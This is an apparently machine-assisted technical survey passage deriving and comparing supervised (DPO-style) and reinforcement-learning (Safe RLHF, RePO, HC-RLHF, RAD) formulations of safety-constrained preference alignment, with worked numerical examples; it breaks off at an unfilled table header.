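# Supervised and reinforcement-learning formulations of safe preference alignment for language models

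## Preference pairs, rewards and the two ways of training on them

In preference alignment, developers train an already capable language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good example answers. Safe preference alignment aims to make the model useful while also training it to decline to give working instructions for theft, fraud or violence. Developers use two families of methods to do this. One uses reinforcement learning to raise a learned usefulness score while keeping a learned measure of harm below a limit. The other fits the language model to a fixed set of labelled response pairs, with no separate scoring model. Under certain conditions the two have the same solution, which can be shown with a little algebra.

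Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Researchers call this probability distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

### From preferences to rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which one an annotator preferred. The usual notation is $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. Such a label gives an order and no quantity. To get from orders to numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

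$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% preference. A reward gap of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, gives odds of four to one, so 80% of annotators should prefer the first response.

The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. This is a limitation for safety, because comparisons alone can show that one response is less harmful than another but not that either is acceptable.

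A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. In the standard recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing their alternative to it, developers take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. If the network predicts a gap of 1.386 and the annotator agrees with the predicted order, the loss on that pair is 0.22. If the annotator chose the other response, it is 1.61.

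### The KL-regularized objective and its solution

Simply maximizing the learned reward is risky. The reward model is accurate only for responses resembling those it was trained on, and a policy that chases the score can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Developers therefore charge the policy for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training. For each prompt, the objective is to maximize

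$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Averaged over the policy's own responses, the second term is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A large KL coefficient β keeps the policy near the reference, while a small one lets the reward dominate.

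This problem has an exact solution, which takes three steps. First, divide the objective by −β, so that maximizing it becomes minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Second, write $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ and merge the logarithms, which gives the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

Third, turn the denominator into a proper distribution. Its values do not sum to one, so divide by their total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and call the result $\pi^*$:

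$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is now to minimize the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. The policy doesn't affect $Z(x)$, and the divergence is zero, its minimum, only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy's probability for each response is the reference probability times the exponential of reward over β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

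Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1.386 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. With β = 1, the exponentials exp(reward/β) are 4 and 1, so the optimal policy produces the better response 80% of the time. With β = 0.5, they are 16 and 1, and the share rises to 94%.

For a real model the formula is hard to use as it stands, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. Comparing two responses removes it. Taking logarithms gives $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r/\beta - \log Z(x)$ for each response, and subtracting one such equation from the other leaves

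$$h_{\pi^*}(y_1,y_2) = \log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The left side, called the log-ratio gap, is how much more the policy favours $y_1$ over $y_2$ than the reference policy does, in log probability. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same identity, with τ in place of β, to build a supervised method for helpfulness and safety together.

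The log-ratio gap measures how much the policy has changed from the reference policy, so we can infer little from it about the policy's final probabilities. If the reference policy in the example had given the better response a probability of only 0.1, the optimal policy at β = 1 would give it 0.31. The gap would still be 1.386, but the model would produce the worse response more than two-thirds of the time.

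### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues turned this identity into a training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The Bradley-Terry model needs only a reward gap, and the identity supplies one: β times the log-ratio gap. Putting that in place of the reward gap in the reward-model loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w, y_l)\big)\big],$$

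where θ stands for the weights of the language model in training and the average runs over the dataset. No reward model appears. The policy plays that part itself, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its implicit reward.

If 80 of 100 annotators prefer $y_1$, the average loss on that pair is lowest where $\sigma(\beta h) = 0.8$, or $\beta h = 1.386$. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the same votes gives the same reward gap, and the optimal policy under the KL-regularized objective has that value of $h$ as its log-ratio gap.

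Each training step raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, weighted by $\sigma(-\beta h)$. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and reference are identical. It falls to 0.2 when $\beta h$ reaches 1.386, and approaches 1 for pairs where the policy favors the loser much more strongly than the reference does. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model could degenerate when trained without this weighting.

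### What "supervised" and "reinforcement learning" mean here

DPO is supervised learning in the sense that the dataset is fixed before training and the loss is a differentiable function of the model's weights. For each pair, the training code computes four log probabilities, two under the policy and two under the reference, and uses the gradient of the loss to update the policy. The model being trained doesn't need to generate responses, so they can come from a different model, and in public datasets they usually do. However, the derivation works best when the reference policy resembles whatever produced the data. When the original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a substitute reference on the winning responses.

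Reinforcement learning works in a loop. The current policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, the code subtracts the KL penalty, and an update raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The loop is needed because generating text involves choosing discrete words, and gradients cannot pass through that choice. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the standard algorithm for the update. It clips the objective so that no single step moves the policy far, and it trains an additional network, the critic, to estimate the expected score. PPO therefore runs four networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several successors that drop the critic to save memory, including GRPO.

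In practice, the two methods differ in which responses they train on. If a policy in a reinforcement-learning loop drifts towards a new kind of answer, the reward model scores that answer, accurately or not. A supervised loss is computed only on the responses in its dataset, and any change in the probability of other text is a side effect.

In Rafailov and colleagues' own comparison, the supervised method, DPO, did at least as well as reinforcement learning with PPO. On a sentiment task, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. On summarization, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and neither task included a safety requirement.

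### Why one preference label is not enough

Everything so far assumes a single standard for which response is better, but helpfulness and harmlessness can favor different responses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which trains a policy by reinforcement learning under a limit on harm, gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response is more helpful because it answers the question fully and in good order, while the other is more harmless because it refuses and mentions the legal risks. An annotator who can name only one winner has to decide how to weigh the two qualities, and annotators weigh them differently. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when asked for a single overall preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when asked about each separately. This improvement is modest. The more serious problem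 with a single label is that it doesn't show whether the winner was chosen for being useful or for being harmless.

Using expert raters does not obviously solve this problem. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 blinded pairwise choices from clinicians, who also scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The model the clinicians preferred most received failing harmlessness scores in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 6.8% for a model near the bottom of the preference ranking. The models were not all tested on the same cases, so these figures cannot be used to rank them. In individual choices, however, surface features such as length and clarity explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than accuracy and harmlessness did. Medical error is a different hazard from helping a criminal, but a single preference label has the same weakness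 in both cases.

### Two datasets with separate labels

Most work on safe alignment addresses this by labelling helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers do this in two stages. The crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They judged the prompt and response together, so a sensible response to a dangerous prompt counts as safe. They then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, under rules that treat an accurate recipe for methamphetamine as both helpful and extremely harmful.

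The larger BeaverTails release holds 333,963 safety annotations of 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, about 55% of them unsafe, and 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, against 62.39% for helpfulness rankings and 60.91% for harmlessness rankings. The yes-or-no safety judgement is thus the most reproducible of the three, which gives some support to methods that rely on it. The same paper compares training on separate labels with training on one composite ranking. Against the starting model, the model trained on separate labels won 85.57% of comparisons on helpfulness and 82.57% on harmlessness, while the model trained on the composite ranking won 65.07% and 68.64%. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the gap cannot be attributed to the labels alone.

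*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is the successor, and many of the later experiments use its dataset. It contains 265,000 labelled answers to 44,600 prompts, with 19 harm categories and three grades of severity, plus 166,800 preferences. Human annotators worked with suggestions from GPT-4. In one published example, a user wants to break into a government database. Both responses recommend targeted phishing emails, and both are labelled "unsafe" with the highest severity. Annotators preferred response A for helpfulness and response B for harmlessness, so B counts as the "safer" response even though it still explains how to commit the crime.

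In many preference pairs, the response marked as safer is itself unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini judged this to be true of 82.2% of 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. One model's judgments are a rough measure, but at that rate, a method that treats "safer" as "safe" would mostly train the language model to produce harmful text.

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's older collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, has the same fault. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) counts 87.2% of the dataset's rejected responses as safe, since "rejected" there often means only less helpful.

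With both kinds of label, a training example consists of a prompt, two responses and a safety label for each response. *BSO* (2026), a later supervised method, writes this as $(x, y_w, y_l, s_w, s_l)$. Papers differ in how they code safety and order the pair. Dai and colleagues code a harmful response as +1 and a harmless one as −1, and in their harmlessness data the "winner" is the more harmful response. Zhang and colleagues instead give safe responses the higher value and always order the pair by helpfulness.

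A pair can have two safe responses, two unsafe ones, or one of each. The difficult case is a pair in which the unsafe response is more helpful than the safe one. Suppose annotators judging helpfulness prefer an unsafe response to a refusal by four to one, and a developer runs DPO on the helpfulness labels alone with β = 0.1, one of the values Rafailov and colleagues tried. The reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.386, and dividing it by β gives a log-ratio gap of 13.86. At the optimum, the odds of the unsafe response over the refusal are about a million times what they were in the reference policy.

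## Ways to state the safety requirement

Researchers use the phrase "safe alignment" for several different optimization problems. All of them build on the KL-regularized objective, averaged over prompts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Here $r$ measures only helpfulness. A second function, the cost $c(x,y)$, measures harm and is usually positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one. The problems differ in how they use the cost.

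| Problem | What the policy must do |
|---|---|
| Combined reward | Maximize $J$ with a single score $f(r,c)$ in place of $r$; no constraint |
| Expected-cost constraint | Maximize $J$ subject to $\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[c(x,y)] \le b$ |
| Hard constraint | Maximize $J$ subject to $c(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every $y$ with $\pi(y \mid x) > 0$ |
| High-confidence constraint | Maximize $J$ subject to $\Pr_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[c(x,y)] \le b\big) \ge 1-\delta$ |

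The developer chooses the limit $b$. In the last row, $D$ is the data used for training and testing, and $\delta$ is the chance of failure the developer will tolerate.

If the cost is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, the average cost is the probability of an unsafe response. An expected-cost constraint with $b = 0$ is then the same as the hard constraint. The two constraints differ when costs are graded and can be negative, as they are in most of the reinforcement-learning work. A standard language model gives every possible text some positive probability, so it can approach the hard constraint but never meet it.

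### A combined reward

The simplest combined reward is $r - \nu c$, with a fixed weight $\nu$. At $\nu = 1$, a response with 2 more units of cost than another still scores higher if it has 3 more units of reward. A response can therefore be preferred at any level of harm if it is helpful enough.

Meta used a different rule for its chat model, which *Llama 2* (2023) describes. Two reward models score each response, one for safety ($R_s$) and one for helpfulness ($R_h$), and a high safety score means a safe response. The combined score is

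$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15, \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The developers put the tag on prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. Helpfulness doesn't count for those prompts, but it is the only score that counts for other prompts unless the safety score falls below the threshold. The training code then rescales the result and subtracts the KL penalty.

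On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. If that 55% rate held for untagged prompts, the rule would score almost half of the unsafe responses to them on helpfulness alone.

The rule can also favour the less safe of two responses. For example, two useless answers to an untagged prompt might each have a helpfulness score of 0.05. If one has a safety score of 0.14, its combined score is also 0.14, while an answer with a safety score of 0.16 passes the threshold and gets a combined score of only 0.05.

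### Safe RLHF and the expected-cost constraint

Dai and colleagues begin with the hard constraint, but guaranteeing the safety of every potential response is not straightforward with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost instead. Their method, Safe RLHF, uses a reward model and a cost model. They initialize both from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and train the reward model on helpfulness comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

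Since comparisons alone can't settle which responses should have a cost above zero, Dai and colleagues add the safety labels to the cost model's loss. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_w) - c(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\, c(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\, c(y_l)\big),$$

where $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The last two terms are comparisons as well. They compare each response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero.

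Suppose the model gives a harmful response a cost of 2 and a harmless one a cost of −1. The comparison term is 0.05 and the label terms are 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 10 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.05, but the total rises to 9.05 because the harmless response now has a cost of 9. So the labels fix the zero point, and the comparisons grade responses on either side of it. When Dai and colleagues instead used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less effectively.

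With both models in place, the constrained problem becomes an unconstrained one through the Lagrangian, which attaches a price $\lambda$ to each unit of excess cost:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - b.$$

$J_R$ is the expected reward. If a policy exceeds the limit, $J_C$ is positive and the inner maximum is infinite. If it stays within the limit, the maximizing $\lambda$ makes the second term zero, leaving only the reward term.

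Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier:

1. The policy generates responses, and the two models score them.
2. A PPO step changes the policy's weights to increase $(r - \lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$. The division stops a large multiplier from producing huge steps.
3. The code estimates $J_C$ from a moving average of recent costs and updates the multiplier by $\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k)$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate.

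In the first of their three training rounds, Dai and colleagues set the cost limit $b$ to 0, $\alpha$ to 0.01 and the initial multiplier $\lambda$ to 1. An average cost of 5 would raise $\lambda$ to 1.05 in one update, and an average of −5 would lower it to 0.95. The update changes the logarithm of $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ never becomes negative. In the later rounds, they tightened the limit to −3.

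This algorithm doesn't solve exactly the problem in the table. The code subtracts half of the KL penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost. Working these terms through step 2, and leaving PPO's clipping aside, the policy maximizes

$$r - \lambda c - \tfrac{1+\lambda}{2}\,\beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

up to a constant factor. The effective KL coefficient is β when $\lambda = 1$ and 2β when $\lambda = 3$, so raising the price of harm also pulls the policy closer to the reference. The full loss includes an imitation term on ordinary instruction data too, with a weight of 8 in the first round and 1 in the last. A supervised method could match the textbook problem at a fixed β and still produce a different policy from this code.

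### Safety compensation and the hard constraint

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

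To see what training would do, suppose the unsafe answer has a reward of 4, and that the model could instead refuse the second prompt at a reward of 0 and a cost of −5. Let $p$ be the probability of the unsafe answer. The average cost over the two prompts is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-10 + 5p - 5(1-p)\big] = 5p - 7.5.$$

This is below zero even at $p = 1$. If we ignore the KL penalty, the best policy always gives the unsafe answer. Safe RLHF would make this worse, because a negative $J_C$ lowers the multiplier, which weakens the penalty on the unsafe answer to the second prompt.

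Tightening the limit helps only a little. With $b = -3$, the policy can still give the unsafe answer 90% of the time, and with $b = -5$, half of the time. The policy could also meet the limit of −3 by making the first answer milder, so that its cost is −11, and leaving the second unchanged. A separate limit for each prompt would not fully solve the problem either, because the average also runs over different responses to the same prompt.

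Peng and colleagues return to the hard constraint with a method called Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO). It sets negative costs to zero before averaging, so the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{c(x,y), 0\}\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In the example, the first prompt contributes nothing to the penalty, however mild the answer. The unsafe answer to the second prompt scores $4 - 5\lambda$ and the refusal scores 0, so refusing is better when $\lambda$ is above 0.8. The KL term keeps some probability on the unsafe answer. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability and β = 1, the model gives the unsafe answer about 0.25% of the time at $\lambda = 2$.

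RePO splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses by the sign of their cost $c$. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. After each step, $\lambda$ increases by a learning rate times the average of $\max\{c,0\}$, so it never falls. Peng and colleagues prove that this formulation is equivalent to the hard constraint, but $\lambda$ can grow without bound in the proof, while their code caps it. They avoid the ordinary Lagrangian method because it relies on strong duality, which is likely to fail for a hard constraint.

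Their experiments support the diagnosis. They started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training under the expected-cost constraint did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. In a separate comparison on Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO reached similar average costs (−12.50 and −13.85), but 9.4% of Safe RLHF's responses were unsafe, compared with 3.9% of RePO's. The same cost model produced these figures and supplied the training signal.

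The hard constraint leaves no room for mistakes by the cost model. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model classified about 86% of test responses correctly. Under a hard constraint, training pushes the policy away from every safe response that such a model wrongly marks as unsafe, while unsafe responses that the model gives a negative cost receive no penalty.

### A guarantee about the average

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from samples, so a policy can appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It divides the prompts into a training set and a held-out test set. During training, the policy must satisfy a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

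$$\text{mean cost} + K(\delta) \times \text{standard deviation of cost} \le b,$$

where $K(\delta)$ is larger for a smaller tolerated failure rate or a smaller sample. The finished model then answers $m$ held-out prompts. From their costs, the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound,

$$U = \bar{c} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s_c}{\sqrt{m}},$$

with $\bar{c}$ the sample mean, $s_c$ the sample standard deviation and $t$ the usual quantile of Student's distribution. If $U \le b$, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

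Suppose $b = 0$, $\delta = 0.1$, the sample mean is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 10. With 4,000 test prompts, $U$ is −0.10 and the model passes. With the same sample mean and standard deviation but only 1,000 prompts, $U$ is 0.11 and the algorithm returns nothing.

By the theorem, the probability that the procedure returns a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$. The theorem does not limit the cost of individual responses. If half of a model's costs were −10 and half were 5, as in the compensation example, $U$ would be about −2.35 with 4,000 prompts, and the model would pass easily. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, so an algorithm that never returned a model would also meet this bound.

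Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's label terms, so their loss doesn't set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. This makes an average cost below zero harder to interpret than in Safe RLHF. In 30 trials at $\delta = 0.1$, every model passed the safety test and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. These results are consistent with the theorem, but because the test rejected no models, they don't show how well it catches unsafe ones.

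### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the expected-cost constraint but drop the adaptive multiplier. They argue that alternating updates guarantee a small violation only on average over the course of training. A developer deploys one set of weights, usually the last, and averaging the weights of a large language model over all iterations is impractical. Their replacement is

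$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\{J_C(\theta),\, 0\}$$

with a constant $\lambda$. The penalty is zero while the average cost is within the limit and rises steeply once it exceeds it. There is no multiplier to update, so there is no learning rate for it to tune.

According to their theorem, if rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and $\lambda \ge R/\epsilon$, the policy that exactly optimizes this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the constraint and exceeds the cost limit by at most $\epsilon$. However, the proof assumes that the best constrained policy has a non-negative reward, and the bound can fail without that assumption. For example, let $R = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.6$, so that $\lambda = 1.67$. Suppose a safe answer has a reward of −1 and just meets the limit, while an unsafe answer has a reward of 1 and exceeds it by 1. The unsafe answer scores $1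 - 1.67 = -0.67$, which is higher than the safe answer's −1, so the optimal policy chooses it and exceeds the limit by 1 instead of at most 0.6. Doubling the required $\lambda$ fixes the result.

The choice of $\lambda$ still matters in practice. In an ablation by Pandit and colleagues, values that varied between 3 and 10 during training left many responses to jailbreak prompts unsafe. A fixed value of 30 moved all responses into the safe region but made many of them less helpful.

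Pandit and colleagues state that their constraint applies to the average cost, despite the word "certifiable". Their method averages the costs and then sets a negative result to zero, whereas RePO sets negative costs to zero and then averages. In the compensation example, with costs of −10 and 5, $\lambda$ multiplies 0 in their method and 2.5 in RePO. Their cost model limits how much a very safe response can offset an unsafe one, because it outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1. But a limit of 0.5 on the average would still allow half of the responses to be unsafe.

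This cost model is a classifier trained on safety labels alone. Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons can outweigh labels in Safe RLHF's loss, because $K$ responses produce $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels. In their example, five responses are enough to give a safe response a positive cost. But the loss in Dai and colleagues' paper has two label terms for every comparison, so this count doesn't match it. If one safe response's cost is fixed at −0.9, as in the example, the loss for a pair of safe responses is lowest when the slightly worse one has a cost of −0.45, which still counts as safe.

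The practical complaint has more support. Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 examples and found that it marked 422 of the 466 safe responses as unsafe. This is far less accurate than Dai and colleagues reported, and the reason is unclear. In a test with human evaluators, replacing only the multiplier raised the share of safe responses from 64.0% to 70.3%, while replacing only the cost model raised it to 75.3%.

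### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average with a comparison of cost distributions. Their method is called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of the policy's responses do not exceed, so that $Q_\pi(0.99)$ is exceeded by only the worst 1%. Ideally, $Q_\pi(q)$ would be no higher than the reference policy's $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ at every $q$, a condition known as first-order stochastic dominance. RAD uses a softer constraint:

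$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\}\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

A developer can use the weights $w(q)$ to emphasize the worst responses. To apply the constraint, the code samples responses from both policies, sorts their costs and computes a smoothed version of the integral with usable gradients. The code still adjusts a multiplier during training.

With equal weights, this constraint is looser than a limit on average cost. Any policy that lowers the average cost by $\kappa$ satisfies it, but so do some policies that don't. The integral adds up only the improvements, ignoring any quantile at which the policy has become worse. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses have a cost of −5 and half have a cost of 5, while the new policy's costs are −30 and 6. The integral is 12.5, which satisfies $\kappa = 10$, the value used in the experiments, even though the harmful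 half has become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the integral doesn't certify dominance by itself, but report that the ignored part typically approaches zero as training converges.

Putting all the weight on the worst half reduces the integral in the example to zero, so the policy fails. The published results follow the same pattern. The trained cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for a version of RAD weighted towards the highest costs. Adding a constant to every cost shifts both distributions equally and leaves the constraint unchanged, so RAD depends less than HC-RLHF on where the cost model's zero lies. The drawback is that RAD defines safety relative to the reference policy, which gave safe responses only 55% of the time in these experiments.

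### The problems behind the supervised methods

The supervised methods target different entries in the table. DPO has no safety requirement of its own, and neither does IPO, which fits the log-ratio gap to a fixed number. Zhang and colleagues' Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO) uses a combined reward. Huang and colleagues' one-shot dualization and SACPO, which applies DPO for one objective and then for the other, both aim to satisfy the expected-cost constraint, so Peng and colleagues group them with Safe RLHF.

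SafeDPO, which relabels preference pairs according to their safety labels, aims at the hard constraint that Dai and colleagues started from and then relaxed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes it as a direct-alignment variant of Safe RLHF. BSO, like SafeDPO, trains on yes-or-no safety labels. Such labels alone provide only the probability of an unsafe response, not a graded cost to average.

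HC-RLHF's final test needs only a finished model, a cost model and fresh prompts, so a developer could also apply it after supervised training. The developer could not tell from the result which problem the training had solved. In the two-prompt example with a limit of zero and no KL penalty, always giving the unsafe answer is the correct solution to the expected-cost problem, but it violates SafeDPO's constraint every time the model answers the second prompt.

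## When a constraint can be replaced by a fixed weight

A supervised loss is computed on a fixed set of response pairs, so it can't directly enforce an expected-cost constraint, which depends on the responses the policy generates. But it can optimize a combined reward $r - \lambda c$ with a fixed weight λ. Under a mild condition, there is a value of λ for which the best policy for the combined reward is also the best policy under the constraint.

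### Why a price can stand in for a limit

For a fixed λ, the best policy has the form derived earlier, with $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Let $b_\lambda$ be the average cost of this policy, and take any other policy π whose average cost is no higher. Then

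$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi) + \lambda\big(b_\lambda - \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\big) \;\le\; J(\pi_\lambda) + \lambda\big(b_\lambda - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]\big) = J(\pi_\lambda).$$

The first step adds a nonnegative term. The second holds because $\pi_\lambda$ maximizes $J - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c]$. So $\pi_\lambda$ has the highest $J$ of all policies with $\mathbb{E}[c] \le b_\lambda$. Maximizing with any fixed weight $\lambda$ therefore solves the constrained problem whose limit is $b_\lambda$.

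A developer usually starts from a limit $b$ and needs the matching price. Raising λ lowers the average cost smoothly, at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}(c)\big].$$

At λ = 0, the average cost is that of the unconstrained policy. As λ grows, the average cost approaches the lowest value that any policy can reach using only responses the reference policy can produce. If the limit $b$ lies strictly between these two values, some finite λ gives an average cost of $b$, and this λ is the optimal multiplier, $\lambda^*$. If the unconstrained policy already meets the limit, $\lambda^* = 0$.

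The mild condition is strict feasibility, or Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to have an average cost strictly below $b$. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) note that this is rarely a problem in practice, since a policy that refuses anything doubtful satisfies it. The hard constraint does not satisfy it, because no policy can give unsafe responses with a probability below zero, and the weight would have to be infinite.

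Papers usually present the result as strong duality. The Lagrangian is $L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - b)$, and the dual function $D(\lambda)$ is its maximum over all policies. For a policy that meets the limit, the Lagrangian is at least $J(\pi)$, so $D(\lambda)$ never falls below the highest $J$ the constraint allows. Strong duality means that the minimum of $D$ equals that highest $J$. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, prove it from the fact that $J$ is concave in the response probabilities.

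In a real model, those probabilities all depend on the same weights, so they can't be set independently, and $J$ is not concave in the weights. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), a paper on models that write database queries, relates the resulting gap to how closely the model can approximate an arbitrary policy. The gap disappears if the model can represent every policy.

### Three responses and a 25% limit

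Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with a reference probability of one third: an unsafe answer with a reward of 2, a safe answer with a reward of 1 and a safe refusal with a reward of 0. Let β = 1. The unsafe answer has a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 0. The limit is $b = 0.25$, so the policy may give the unsafe answer at most 25% of the time.

Without the constraint, the three responses have weights of $e^2$, $e$ and 1, and the policy gives the unsafe answer 66.5% of the time. A price changes the first weight to $e^{2-\lambda}$. For a share of 25%, this weight must be one third of the other two combined:

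$$e^{2-\lambda} = \frac{e+1}{3} = 1.2394, \qquad \lambda^* = 2 - \ln 1.2394 = 1.785.$$

| λ | Unsafe answer | Safe answer | Refusal | Log-ratio gap, unsafe over safe | Log-ratio gap, unsafe over refusal |
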